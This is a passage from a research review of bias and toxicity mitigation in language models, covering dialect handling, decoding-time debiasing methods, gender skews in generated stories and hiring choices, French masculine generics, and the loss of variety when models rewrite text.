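Yang and colleagues conclude that debiased models stay toxic and that detoxified models can become more biased. The Self-Debias results support the first claim, since 60% of prompts still led to toxic text. The PPLM results support the second, since the perplexity gap nearly doubled. The evidence that DExperts increases bias is weak, because its perplexity gap grew slightly while its toxicity gap shrank slightly, and with 175 pairs of prompts either change could be due to chance.

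UDDIA did best on every measure shown here and lowered perplexity. But its program rejects drafts with high perplexity, so a low score results partly from this filtering and doesn't show that the text is more like human writing. UDDIA did much worse on OPT in the LIDAO experiments.

### Dialects in current chat models

Developers now rely mainly on post-training to make models safe, and most recent studies examine its overall effect on dialects without isolating the effect of safety training. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) had models read conversations from a word-guessing game and name the secret word. Post-training improved accuracy for American, Indian and Nigerian English, but the gap between them grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1. The original models solved only 5% to 8% of the games, which left little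 room for a gap, but accuracy still improved most for American English.

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten families of open models through each stage of post-training. They wrote the same requests in several varieties of English and measured how far the replies matched the user's variety. A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all. For British spelling, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.171 before post-training and 0.058 after its preference stage. For AAE, its score fell from 0.022 to almost zero. Post-training therefore made replies more standard for everyone, but the AAE score fell less because it was already near zero.

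OLMo 2 7B could still write AAE when asked, using AAE features at 57% of the rate found in authentic text, compared with 1% in its normal replies. In 2021, detoxified models produced nonsense after some AAE prompts. Current models seem to keep more of the dialect but rarely use it unless asked.

Kou and colleagues also measured how preference training changed the probability of two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English. After adjusting for how likely each reply was before training, they found that training in all ten families favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The difference averaged 0.02 nats per token, which adds up to a factor of about seven over 100 tokens. The prestige of the varieties may not be the reason, because the comparison sets spelling against grammar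 and vocabulary. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in reward models, which score replies during some kinds of preference training. These models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on African-American text than on mainstream white English.

Language models also still predict African American English (AAE) less well than standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six chat models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on real AAE tweets. Even after an opening in AAE, all six gave lower perplexity to a standard continuation than to an AAE one. Part of the difference may come from the test, because Gemini, another language model, wrote the standard versions, and machine-written text is often easy for other models to predict. When the researchers asked the models to choose between the two continuations, Gemma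 3 picked the AAE one 63% of the time.

Identity terms still cause problems, but the pattern has changed. For *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Haq and Saldías collected over 24,000 responses from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models refused more often when users said they were Black. When the request was in AAE or Singlish instead, refusals fell to almost zero, though the answers were more negative on subjects such as politics and religion. Safety training seems to have made these models more sensitive to the word "Black" than to the dialect. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect requests themselves with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results.

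Few studies isolate the effect of safety training, and they don't agree that it harms dialects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the normal Llama 3.1 8B with a version without safeguards. Removing the safeguards changed accuracy by only 1% but increased the model's tendency to give speakers of African American English (AAE) simpler explanations, so the safeguards may have helped. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), training on preferences for helpful and harmless answers left hidden bias against AAE largely unchanged in Llama 3 and Mistral. Commercial models still link AAE tweets with worse character traits, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grows when a model judges an AAE tweet and a standard one together. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) report similar prejudice in German in *Large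 Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. For Hausa, a West African language, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found that safety training was better at teaching a model when to refuse than how to refuse fluently.

Researchers can also steer models toward a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* did this by adding a direction to the hidden states, computed from the average difference between AAE and standard versions of the same text. Perplexity on AAE fell by 4% to 13%. Perplexity on standard English rose by less than 5% for five models but by 19% for the sixth. Three native speakers compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which model had been steered, and found the steered text more natural in 63% of cases and less natural in 11%. Kou and colleagues instead added preference pairs that reward matching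 the user's dialect without exaggerating it. This worked fairly well on a model with one billion parameters, although the model sometimes answered in dialect after a user asked for standard English. The method had little effect on Qwen3 8B.

Kou and colleagues leave it to AAE speakers to decide whether a chatbot should answer in AAE at all. They cite earlier research that found Black Americans want to make that choice themselves. A model can offer the choice only if its training hasn't made AAE so unlikely that the model can't write it well.

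## Rescoring words one at a time in chat models

Training expert models requires text that people have labelled as wanted or unwanted, but two recent methods correct chat models without new training. Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, compares a model's logits with and without part of the prompt. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, has a second model score each word as the chat model proposes it.

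### Subtracting the effect of the context

Xia used multiple-choice questions that come with a context, a passage that pushes the model toward a stereotyped answer. The program runs the model with the context and again without it, then combines the logits. The static rule is

z_new(v) = z_with(v) − γ × (z_with(v) − z_without(v))

At γ = 0.5, each logit moves halfway to the value it would have without the context. At γ = 1, the context's effect on the logits cancels out, and above 1 the rule pushes the model in the opposite direction. The program chooses only among the 20 tokens that the uncorrected model ranks highest, to keep out odd tokens.

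The dynamic rule aims to correct only the tokens that are related to the context:

1. Find the layer, from the 15th onward, where the predictions with and without the context differ most.
2. Average the hidden states of the context's tokens at that layer.
3. For each candidate token, compute the cosine r(v) between its own vector and this average.
4. Multiply the static correction for that token by r(v).

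With γ = 5, the adjustment exactly cancels the context's effect on a token with a cosine of 0.2 and leaves it unchanged for a token with a cosine of 0. When the cosine is negative, the adjustment amplifies the context's effect.

Xia chose the layer using the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to earlier hidden states to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. The stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers diverged most in layers 15 to 20 of Llama 3.1 8B and layers 12 to 15 of Qwen2.5 7B, and the gap was stable afterwards. Xia concludes that the bias is set by then and that the final logits are a safer place to correct it. But a search that starts at layer 15 skips most of the range found for Qwen.

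The table shows the percentage of stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated answers on StereoSet.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With context | 61.5 / 36.5 / 1.7 | 63.2 / 34.9 / 1.9 | 0.28% |
| Context removed | 18.5 / 77.3 / 4.2 | 16.8 / 79.5 / 3.7 | 0.00% |
| Static, γ = 0.5 | 52.6 / 44.9 / 2.4 | 54.1 / 43.7 / 2.2 | 0.19% |
| Static, γ = 1.5 | 20.1 / 63.3 / 15.1 | 21.9 / 61.9 / 16.2 | 1.55% |
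| Dynamic, γ = 5 | 23.4 / 68.4 / 7.6 | 19.3 / 70.0 / 10.7 | 0.61% |
| Dynamic, γ = 20 | 16.6 / 57.6 / 23.6 | 13.9 / 59.0 / 27.1 | 2.26% |

At γ = 5, the dynamic rule cut stereotyped answers by 62% on Llama and 69% on Qwen. Xia says reductions of this size held across datasets, but in the paper's own figures, stereotyped answers fell by only 24% on Winogender, which tests whom a pronoun refers to, and 23% on BBQ.

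Xia also treats fewer stereotyped answers as always better, whereas the ideal result on StereoSet is an even split between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers. Excluding unrelated answers, Llama chose the stereotype 63% of the time before correction and 26% after the dynamic rule at γ = 5, which is about twice as far from 50% as it was before. The weakest static setting came closest to an even split, at 54%, with hardly any more unrelated answers.

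Removing the context did better than either rule by Xia's own measures, and applying the rules already requires running the model without the context. A context is worth keeping because it usually contains information the user wants the model to use, but these tests don't measure whether the correction preserves that information. At γ = 1 the static rule gives the same logits as removing the context, yet Llama chose the stereotype 31.7% of the time under the rule and 18.5% with the context removed. A difference in how the program picked the answers might explain this gap.

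The claim of "minimal fluency loss" is based on the share of invalid answers, which measures only how often the model failed to produce one of three permitted letters. The rise in unrelated answers is more informative, because a model that more often picks an irrelevant sentence over two sensible ones has become worse at language. Xia did not measure perplexity or evaluate free text.

### Did editing hidden layers have to fail?

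For comparison, Xia added a bias direction, computed from 500 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped prompts, to the hidden states at layer 16. At all four strengths, 97% of the outputs were invalid. Xia attributes this to a conflict with the model's safety training but did not test this explanation. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) edited layers 13 and 14 of Mistral 7B and improved validation accuracy on BBQ by 13.6%, while the MMLU score fell by 3.8%. The high rate of invalid outputs may therefore be specific to Xia's setup.

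### Masking the group term

A related method, *COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), limits the correction so that it can't overshoot. It replaces group terms in the prompt, such as "Latino", with a neutral placeholder, then mixes the logits from the original and masked prompts using Xia's static formula, with a strength of at most 1. On Llama 2 13B, the rate of biased decisions on BBQ fell from 0.27 to 0.14.

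They also used MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of generated text resembles human text, where higher is better. The MAUVE score stayed at 0.79, and perplexity rose only from 15.3 to 15.4. These results are better evidence of natural language than Xia offers, but they provide little evidence about sentences that mention social groups. If a prompt contains no group term, the original and masked versions are identical, so mixing them changes nothing.

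A second step allows only tokens whose probability is above a threshold in both the mixed and the masked predictions. In one worked example the threshold is 0.06, so at most 16 tokens could pass. After "he prepared the reports", only four pass, and the filter rules out "before" and "because", which a human writer could easily choose. The perplexity figure was presumably calculated without this filter, since it would otherwise be infinite.

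At the setting used, the filter is statistically guaranteed to keep the correct next token available at least 90% of the time on average. The guarantee applies to each step separately. If the steps were independent and each just met the guarantee, all the correct tokens in a 20-token text would stay available only 12% of the time.

### A judge for every word

Raheem's method works through a model's text interface, without access to logits. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each proposed word a bias score, where 1 means entirely fair, and a utility score, where 1 means perfectly fluent. There are three schemes:

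- **Best-of-N** takes eight candidate words and keeps the one with the best weighted average of the two scores.
- **Sequential** asks the judge for a criticism whenever the bias score is below 0.8, for example that a word implies surgeons must be men. The writing model then tries again, up to five times.
- **Constitutional** has the writing model check its own word against eight written principles and revise it up to four times.

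Raheem tested them on 200 prompts with one missing word, half in English and half in Urdu, covering eight kinds of bias. Many follow the pattern "The ... person is known for being ...", with a social group in the first gap. The table shows the scores before and after the Sequential scheme, which did best on fairness for every model in both languages.

| Writing model | Bias score, English | Utility, English | Bias score, Urdu | Utility, Urdu |
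|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.522 → 0.916 | 0.954 → 0.988 | 0.614 → 0.915 | 0.902 → 0.981 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.557 → 0.920 | 0.960 → 0.977 | 0.584 → 0.836 | 0.726 → 0.939 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.527 → 0.865 | 0.934 → 0.995 | 0.621 → 0.902 | 0.784 → 0.942 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.532 → 0.883 | 0.839 → 0.971 | 0.592 → 0.888 | 0.542 → 0.914 |

The largest gain is 0.394, which Raheem rounds to 0.40. Best-of-N slightly lowered the English bias scores of the three small models. Raheem attributes this to the models proposing nearly the same word eight times, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a decline.

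The gains are hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini also measured the results. The Sequential scheme keeps revising until the judge's bias score reaches 0.8, and the evaluation then uses the same score from the same judge. A high result shows that the writing model can produce text this judge scores highly. Raheem acknowledges that no people rated the output, so the bias and utility scores, including those for Urdu, don't show that the text resembles human writing.

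In the free-writing test, the models continued ten English prompts for 20 words each, with a check at every word. GPT-4o-mini's bias score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65, and its utility stayed above 0.78. The small models often lost coherence, and Llama's utility fell as low as 0.14 under Best-of-N. Raheem suggests that stopping at every word disrupts their ability to plan a sentence.

To reduce computation, a gate first uses the writing model to check whether the next word could reinforce a stereotype, and the program runs the full scheme only if the answer is yes. The gate flagged 6.5% of words for Qwen, 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 19.5% for Llama and 95.5% for Gemma, where it was useless. Even on GPT-4o-mini, it increased the Sequential scheme's total from 2.23 to 2.72 model runs per word. Runs of the judge fell from 1.15 to 0.51, but runs of the writing model rose from 1.08 to 2.21. The gate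 did save computation for the other two schemes.

One prompt describes a new lead surgeon entering an operating room, where the nurses "immediately looked to". GPT-4o-mini originally continued with "him", and the judge gave the text a bias score of 0.30. The Sequential scheme changed the word to "her", which raised the score to 1.00. A program that applied this judgement consistently would make every such surgeon a woman. Neither pronoun is biased in a single story. The skew exists only across many stories, so a judge that scores one text at a time can't measure it. The fluency scores are also too high. A continuation that began "them for guidance with expectation and confidence ready to" received 0.80.

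Other research on model judges is mixed. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), a judge's bias scores followed the overall trend of human ratings, although people used a narrower range. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that model judges agree with each other more than people do, which can hide real disagreement on contested questions. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), Ryu, Lee and colleagues added typos and informal spelling to 3,822 responses. At realistic levels of noise, this changed about 2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and up to 12% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Changes from neutral to biased outnumbered the reverse by as much as 120 to 1. They argue that a single fragment can trigger a verdict of bias, while a neutral verdict requires the whole context. If so, a judge that reads unfinished sentences may be especially likely to object to harmless words.

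### Prompting as the comparison

An instruction in the prompt also changes the probability of every later word, without requiring a program to adjust logits or score candidates. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested several such instructions with WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a model must decide which of two workers a pronoun refers to. They measured how much the model's rate of choosing each of 40 occupations differed between "he" and "she". The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

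| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 9.9 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| Instruction to be fair | 25.8 | 11.8 | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original terms | 5.7 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| Claim that most workers defy the stereotype | 9.3 | 18.1 | 12.3 | 19.9 |

(The paper's uncorrected results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral are identical to two decimal places in every column, so one set is probably a copying error.)

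Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no strategy consistently stopped the base model's bias from carrying over. They based this on the correlation between the 40 gaps in the model's basic next-word predictions and the gaps after prompting. With the placeholder prompt, the correlation stayed at 0.88 or above for three of the four models. But correlation doesn't measure whether the gaps shrank, so even a prompt that halved every gap would give a correlation of 1. The placeholder prompt reduced the average gap in all four models, by 36% to 80%, so it worked better for gender than their conclusion suggests, though Falcon's accuracy on unambiguous sentences fell from 93% to 77%. In a wider test, the same prompt left the correlations for age and socio-economic status almost unchanged.

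GPT-4 rated the fluency and coherence of the answers at 4.74 out of 5 without debiasing and between 4.31 and 4.60 with the most effective prompts. The drop is less than 0.5 points, but the models were answering multiple-choice questions, so the ratings are weak evidence of how debiasing would affect stories or letters.

Prompts to self-correct lowered Qwen3 8B's scores in *Self-Debias* by 13.5 points, more than they lowered Llama 3.1 8B's. General requests for fairness can also make a model deny real differences. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) asked models questions whose correct answers distinguish between groups, such as whom a synagogue may prefer when hiring a director. Four debiasing prompts made three large models worse at answering these questions in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation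 would then say that neither gender was.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can recognise such differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Asking the model whether the group difference mattered before asking for a decision gave the best recognition of relevant differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. However, supplying the correct answer to the first question didn't always improve the decision, so failing to recognise relevant differences is only part of the problem.

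### One sentence, corrected word by word

Masking a group term can remove necessary information, as Fayyazi and colleagues show with the sentence "The Jewish holiday begins at sundown". Suppose that after "The Jewish holiday begins at", a model makes "sundown" 30 times as likely as "midnight". With "Jewish" masked, "midnight" is four times as likely as "sundown", since many other holidays start then. Mixing the logits at a strength of 0.6 leaves "sundown" only 1.7 times as likely as "midnight". At Xia's γ = 1.5, "midnight" becomes about 44 times as likely as "sundown", and the model will almost always state something false about Judaism. The formula suppresses the fact as it would a bias because both depend on the word "Jewish". Fayyazi and colleagues let users exempt such terms, but someone has to identify them in advance.

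A gate could cause a different problem by flagging the word "Jewish" itself. The revision "The religious holiday begins at sundown" would be fluent and would probably satisfy a judge, but the reader would no longer know that the holiday was Jewish.

Suppose the model continues the original sentence with "so nobody expects him to finish the work". The whole sentence insinuates that a Jewish colleague is unreliable, but each word is ordinary, and "nobody expects him to" could just as easily be followed by "work late". By the time the insinuation is clear, a word-by-word program has already accepted most of the sentence and can change only the words still to come.

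The bias can also be too small to notice at any one word. If each of the clause's eight words is 25% more likely after "Jewish" than after "Christian", the whole clause is about six times as likely. Comparing logits can detect these small shifts when the prompt names the group, but it can't distinguish them from the legitimate shift toward "sundown". It also misses them when the group is implied by a surname or neighbourhood that nobody has marked for masking.

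Raheem proposes judging whole sentences or paragraphs in future work. A judge could then consider the insinuation and the reason for the word "Jewish" together, but it would still need many texts to determine whether the model writes such sentences more often about one group than another.

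## How chat training changes the gender of people in generated stories

A gender skew shows up only across many stories, so several recent studies have counted male and female characters in thousands of generated texts. These studies mostly test chat models, whose probabilities developers have changed through post-training. Post-training rarely aims for a particular gender ratio, but it can still change how often a model writes about women.

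### From base model to chat model

OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through three stages after its first training on large text collections:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used about 2.1 million requests with example replies. Training raises the probability of each token in the example reply.
2. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) used pairs of preferred and rejected replies.
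3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) used tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. Training makes successful attempts more likely.

Fine-tuning moves a model's probabilities toward the proportions in its examples. Each example that continues "The nurse said that" with "she" raises the logit of "she" in proportion to 1 − P(she), and each one that continues with "he" lowers it in proportion to P(she). These changes cancel out once P(she) equals the share of "she" in the examples.

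Preference training can accidentally change the gender of characters. If people choose one of two stories for its plot, and that story happens to be about a woman, training raises the probability of her name and pronouns along with everything else in the text.

### One model at four stages

Gadhia and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 write stories about fictional workers before post-training and after each stage of it. They combined 15 occupations with two levels of education. Half the 19,200 stories came from prompts that stated the person's gender, and the other half from prompts that asked the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. Another language model labelled the gender of each character. Its label was correct for 90.5% of the stories whose prompts stated the gender.

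Post-training raised the odds of a female character. The last two columns convert the odds ratios into shares for two invented occupations.

| Stage | Odds relative to base model | 95% interval | If the base model wrote 50% women | If it wrote 10% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% | 20% |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% | 24% |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% | 26% |

Most of the increase came with fine-tuning, but the prompt changed at the same step. A base model doesn't follow instructions, so its prompt was a description that broke off at the start of a story, while the chat versions received a direct request. The jump from the base model to SFT therefore combines the effects of training and prompt. The three later versions all received the same prompt, so comparisons among them are cleaner, but their intervals overlap so much that the further rise is uncertain.

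The stories over-represented women relative to US labour statistics in all but the most male-dominated occupations. The base model already did this for nearly all of the 84 occupations studied, and the gap widened at each stage of post-training.

The stereotypes also persisted, as they did in the chat models Chen and colleagues tested. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, but only 0.006 times as high for carpenters. However, these odds ratios come from a regression that assumes post-training has the same proportional effect on every occupation, so they can't show whether post-training reduced the differences between occupations.

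Nothing in the fine-tuning data obviously explains the rise. The data contains 2.41 million female words, such as "she" and "mother", only 7.7% more than the 2.24 million male ones. Most mentions of the 15 occupations were of men, which should have pushed the model toward men. But that finding comes from a classifier run only on the users' requests, and fine-tuning normally trains a model on the replies. The fiction in the data could also lean strongly toward women without this showing in the overall word count. Counting the main characters in the example stories would test this. The team didn't examine the preference pairs or the reward tasks.

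The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of deliberate debiasing either, because fine-tuning teaches many skills at once and safety examples are only part of the data. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train a second copy of the model without those examples.

Post-training also changed how the model wrote about women when the prompt stated their gender. In the base model, stories about women varied more in content than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. After the final stage of post-training, they varied less, by about 0.49 standard deviations, because variety had increased a lot in stories about men but hardly at all in stories about women. The minimum-change formula, by contrast, would change how often women appear but not what the model writes about them.

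### One gender per occupation

A model can generate more women overall and still make most occupations look more segregated than they are. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models for profiles of people in 41 US occupations and collected over 1.5 million, usually 10,000 for each occupation and model. Each profile had seven fields, including name, gender and ethnicity.

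In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every person the same gender. GPT-4 gave 99% of people the same gender, and Gemini 2.5 gave 89%. Jobs that mostly employ one gender were held almost entirely by that gender in the stories. Always picking the most probable token would have this effect, as would the collapse that Jiang and colleagues saw after DPO, but the study didn't test the cause.

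The majority gender in the stories didn't always match the majority in the real workforce. The majority switched in 27 of 164 combinations of occupation and model, and in 20 of those it switched to women. Women make up 23% of US chefs, but most chefs in each of the four models' stories were women. In Gemini's stories, the share of women among software developers rose from 20% to 85%.

Suppose women make up 10%, 45% and 90% of workers in three jobs, but 0%, 100% and 100% of those workers in a model's stories. The model has exaggerated the imbalance in the first and third jobs and turned a slight male majority in the second into an entirely female workforce. It has also raised the average share of women from 48% to 67%. This is close to what van der Linden and colleagues describe, since women were modestly over-represented on average across the occupations. Their regression is less clear. For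 an occupation where 36% of workers are women, the regression puts the share in the stories 6.1 points too low when all four models are pooled, although three of the four have shares 7 to 11 points too high when measured separately.

### Why other stories contain more men

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) found the opposite skew, toward men, in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*. They asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They then asked eight models the same question and had them write material for films, videos and podcasts about a person in each role.

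When asked directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers that matched the local surveys well, with an average correlation of 0.81. On a rough conversion from the survey scale, those answers implied that 44% of people in these roles were men, but men made up 66% of the characters in the media the same models generated. For cooks, the share of men was 16% in the direct answers and 79% in the generated media.

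The shift was large in Hindi and Yoruba and also significant in Swahili, but absent in Hausa. When the researchers asked in English for stories about Indians, Kenyans or Nigerians, the shift was small and not statistically significant. An English-only evaluation would therefore have missed most of the problem in those countries.

| Study | Task | Prompt mentions gender? | Compared with | Main result |
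|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadhia and colleagues | Stories about workers | Yes | Base model and US workforce | More women, except in the most male jobs |
| Van der Linden and colleagues | Profiles with fixed fields | Yes | US workforce | Most jobs close to one gender |
| Kazemi and colleagues | Films, videos and podcasts | No | Direct answers and local surveys | More men |

Several differences could produce these results. Nearly half of the roles in the media study were household tasks, which many people see as women's work. This leaves more room for a shift toward men. Kazemi and colleagues also cite research that found about three male characters for every female one in film and television, so a model that imitates scripts well will write mostly men. Its stories would resemble human media but misrepresent what people in the country believe.

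In the OLMo 3 experiment, raising the sampling temperature by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a female character by 0.71. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different shares of female characters if they use different temperatures. Their results can also differ if they identify gender differently, for example from names or from pronouns.

Prompt wording may be especially important. Both studies that found a higher share of women than in the workforce used prompts that asked for a gender, which may activate what a chat model learned in its training on fairness. The media prompts never mentioned gender. When the researchers added an instruction to balance the genders, or not to default to a male character, seven of the eight models overshot toward women. With the request for balance, the correlation between GPT-5.1's characters and the local surveys fell from 0.45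 to −0.22. These instructions do more than mention gender, and the researchers didn't test an unrelated instruction, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Running the OLMo 3 prompts with and without the word "gender" would be a simple test.

Training data can also reverse the direction of the difference, making a model's characters more female than its direct answers. Of the eight models, only UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, showed this reversal, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The model's developers had fine-tuned it on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers.

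### Girls who like football

In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) tested whether chat models treat male and female stereotypes alike. They wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a schoolchild, such as one about ballet and one about football, and asked three OpenAI models to imagine a writer with "a name, an age and a gender". They made each request ten times. Their index is 0 if the model always follows the stereotype and 1 if it always goes against it.

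| Model | Sentences with female stereotypes | Sentences with male stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 |

GPT-3.5 attributed the football sentence to a girl all ten times. It also chose a girl nine times out of ten for a child who had drawn "a boy with blonde curls" as a self-portrait. When asked why, it mentioned diversity in five of those nine cases. Fulgu and Capraro conclude that post-training probably caused the asymmetry, because efforts to include women in male roles have received more attention than efforts to include men in female roles. They didn't test a base model, and a chat model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence of the cause.

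A general tendency to choose girls would produce the same pattern. If a model without this tendency chose a girl for 10% of the sentences with male stereotypes and 90% of those with female ones, multiplying the odds of a girl by 10 for every sentence would raise these shares to 53% and 99%. The index would then be 0.53 for male stereotypes and 0.01 for female ones, close to the GPT-3.5 results, without any special treatment of girls in male roles. The experiment had no neutral sentences, which would have revealed such a tendency. The OLMo 3 base model already favored female characters before post-training, so the tendency could also begin earlier than the authors suppose.

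### Hiring decisions that favour women

Researchers who worked on word embeddings worried that biased programs would mark down women's job applications. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* by Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found that chat models instead favored women's applications. The study covered 29 models and 177 occupations. For each model, the researchers made 70,800 pairs of résumés with varied qualifications and asked the model to choose one from each pair. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status.

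With qualifications held equal, chat models selected women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In earlier experiments, human employers also favored women, but by only 4%, and they gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black applicants and 41% fewer to disabled ones. The comparison is loose because the models chose between two invented candidates whose race and gender were stated explicitly.

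For the ten chat models with a base version for comparison, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, from about 3% to 13%. But the base models' choices were nearly random, and post-training also increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the weight of being a woman grew by only about 10% to 50%, and the weight of disability shrank. Much of the amplification in the paper's title therefore comes from chat models making all kinds of decisions more consistently. A male applicant would still face the full 13% disadvantage.

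Wang and colleagues also examined the safety examples in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, which has 2.15 million examples in total. About 6,400 of the safety examples, or 5.8%, mention gender. Disability appeared less often than gender or race, especially in conversations that argue for equal treatment, and the researchers suggest that this explains why disabled candidates didn't benefit. That is plausible, but it rests on three groups in the data for one model family. Nobody retrained the model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty disappeared.

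The résumés stated gender openly, so these results don't settle Gonen and Goldberg's worry about programs that discriminate through indirect clues.

### Stereotypes beneath acceptable answers

Chat models can avoid stereotypes in answers to direct questions and still reproduce them in less obvious tasks. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this with the LLM Word Association Test, which Bai and colleagues developed from the Implicit Association Test for people. The model receives a list of words and assigns each to one of two groups. The score is

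share of one set of words given to its stereotyped group + share of the other set given to its stereotyped group − 1

If a model assigns seven of eight science words to boys and six of eight humanities words to girls, the score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1, or 0.625. A score of 0 means no overall association, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. Bai and colleagues found consistent stereotypes in models that had shown little bias on direct tests. The 2026 paper compares models' ordinary answers with their answers after long reasoning, and reports that reasoning reduces the bias selectively.

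The test forces a choice between two groups, so a model can score highly by identifying which answer fits a familiar stereotype. A high score doesn't show that the stereotype would affect a story or a hiring decision. The media experiment compares a model's stated beliefs with the characters it writes, so it is stronger evidence of a gap between the two in practice.

Hidden differences can also disadvantage men. Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 whether it would be acceptable to harass someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale where 7 means strong agreement, the average answer was 3.34 for harassing a man and 1 for harassing a woman. This kind of difference disappeared when they asked GPT-4 to rank moral violations directly.

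### Masculine forms in French

In French, gender bias can be part of ordinary grammar. "Les étudiants" ("the students") can refer to male students or to a mixed group. Linguists call the second use a masculine generic. Psychological experiments have found that it leads readers to think of men more often, even when the writer means to include everyone.

In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) gave six chat models everyday requests in French that didn't refer to a particular person. The models used a masculine generic in 27.57% of replies when the request contained none, and in 78.55% when it contained one. Part of this increase is due to the subject, since a request about students is likely to produce an answer about students. But masculine generics also rose as a share of all nouns for people, from 54–59% to 77–80%, so the models seem to copy the user's style as well.

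The models used masculine generics about as often as people did, at an overall rate between those of two collections of human answers. Among replies that mentioned people, 69% to 76% contained a masculine generic, with no clear difference between humans and models. Inclusive forms, such as "il ou elle" ("he or she"), made up less than 1% of nouns for people in both human and model replies. Neutral nouns, such as "personne" ("person"), were much more common, at around 15% to 19%.

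A developer who wants fewer masculine generics would therefore have to move the model away from current French usage, at least as these two collections represent it. Neutral nouns are already common, so they would require a smaller change than inclusive endings. Less familiar forms also carry a risk of errors. Llama 3 8B used compact endings such as "vendeur(euse)" more than the other models, but sometimes got them wrong or added them to nouns that don't refer to people. Doyen and Todirascu tested older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and didn't compare them with base models, so their results don't show what post-training contributed.

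### Less variety after rewriting

A model can also make language less natural by making everyone's writing more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied this in rewriting generally, not in bias mitigation. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release.

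The researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing and measured how much the scores varied. They report that rewriting cut this variance by 21% to 50%, though one statistically significant reduction was only 18%. The largest drop, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, came when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, but this rise could be due to chance.

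Rewriting changed the meaning of the texts little, according to an automatic comparison, but it weakened clues about who wrote them. A classifier's score for identifying an author's gender fell from 0.694 to 0.623, where guessing scored 0.495. Its errors also leaned towards men, with more of the rewritten texts labelled as theirs. Neutral requests to improve a text can thus shift its style toward one group.

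This seems to conflict with the OLMo 3 experiment, where post-training made stories more varied in wording and content, but the studies made different comparisons. Gadhia and colleagues compared a chat model with its own base version, which may repeat itself a lot, while Sourati and colleagues compared chat models with many human writers. A chat model can be more varied than its base version and still much less varied than a thousand people.

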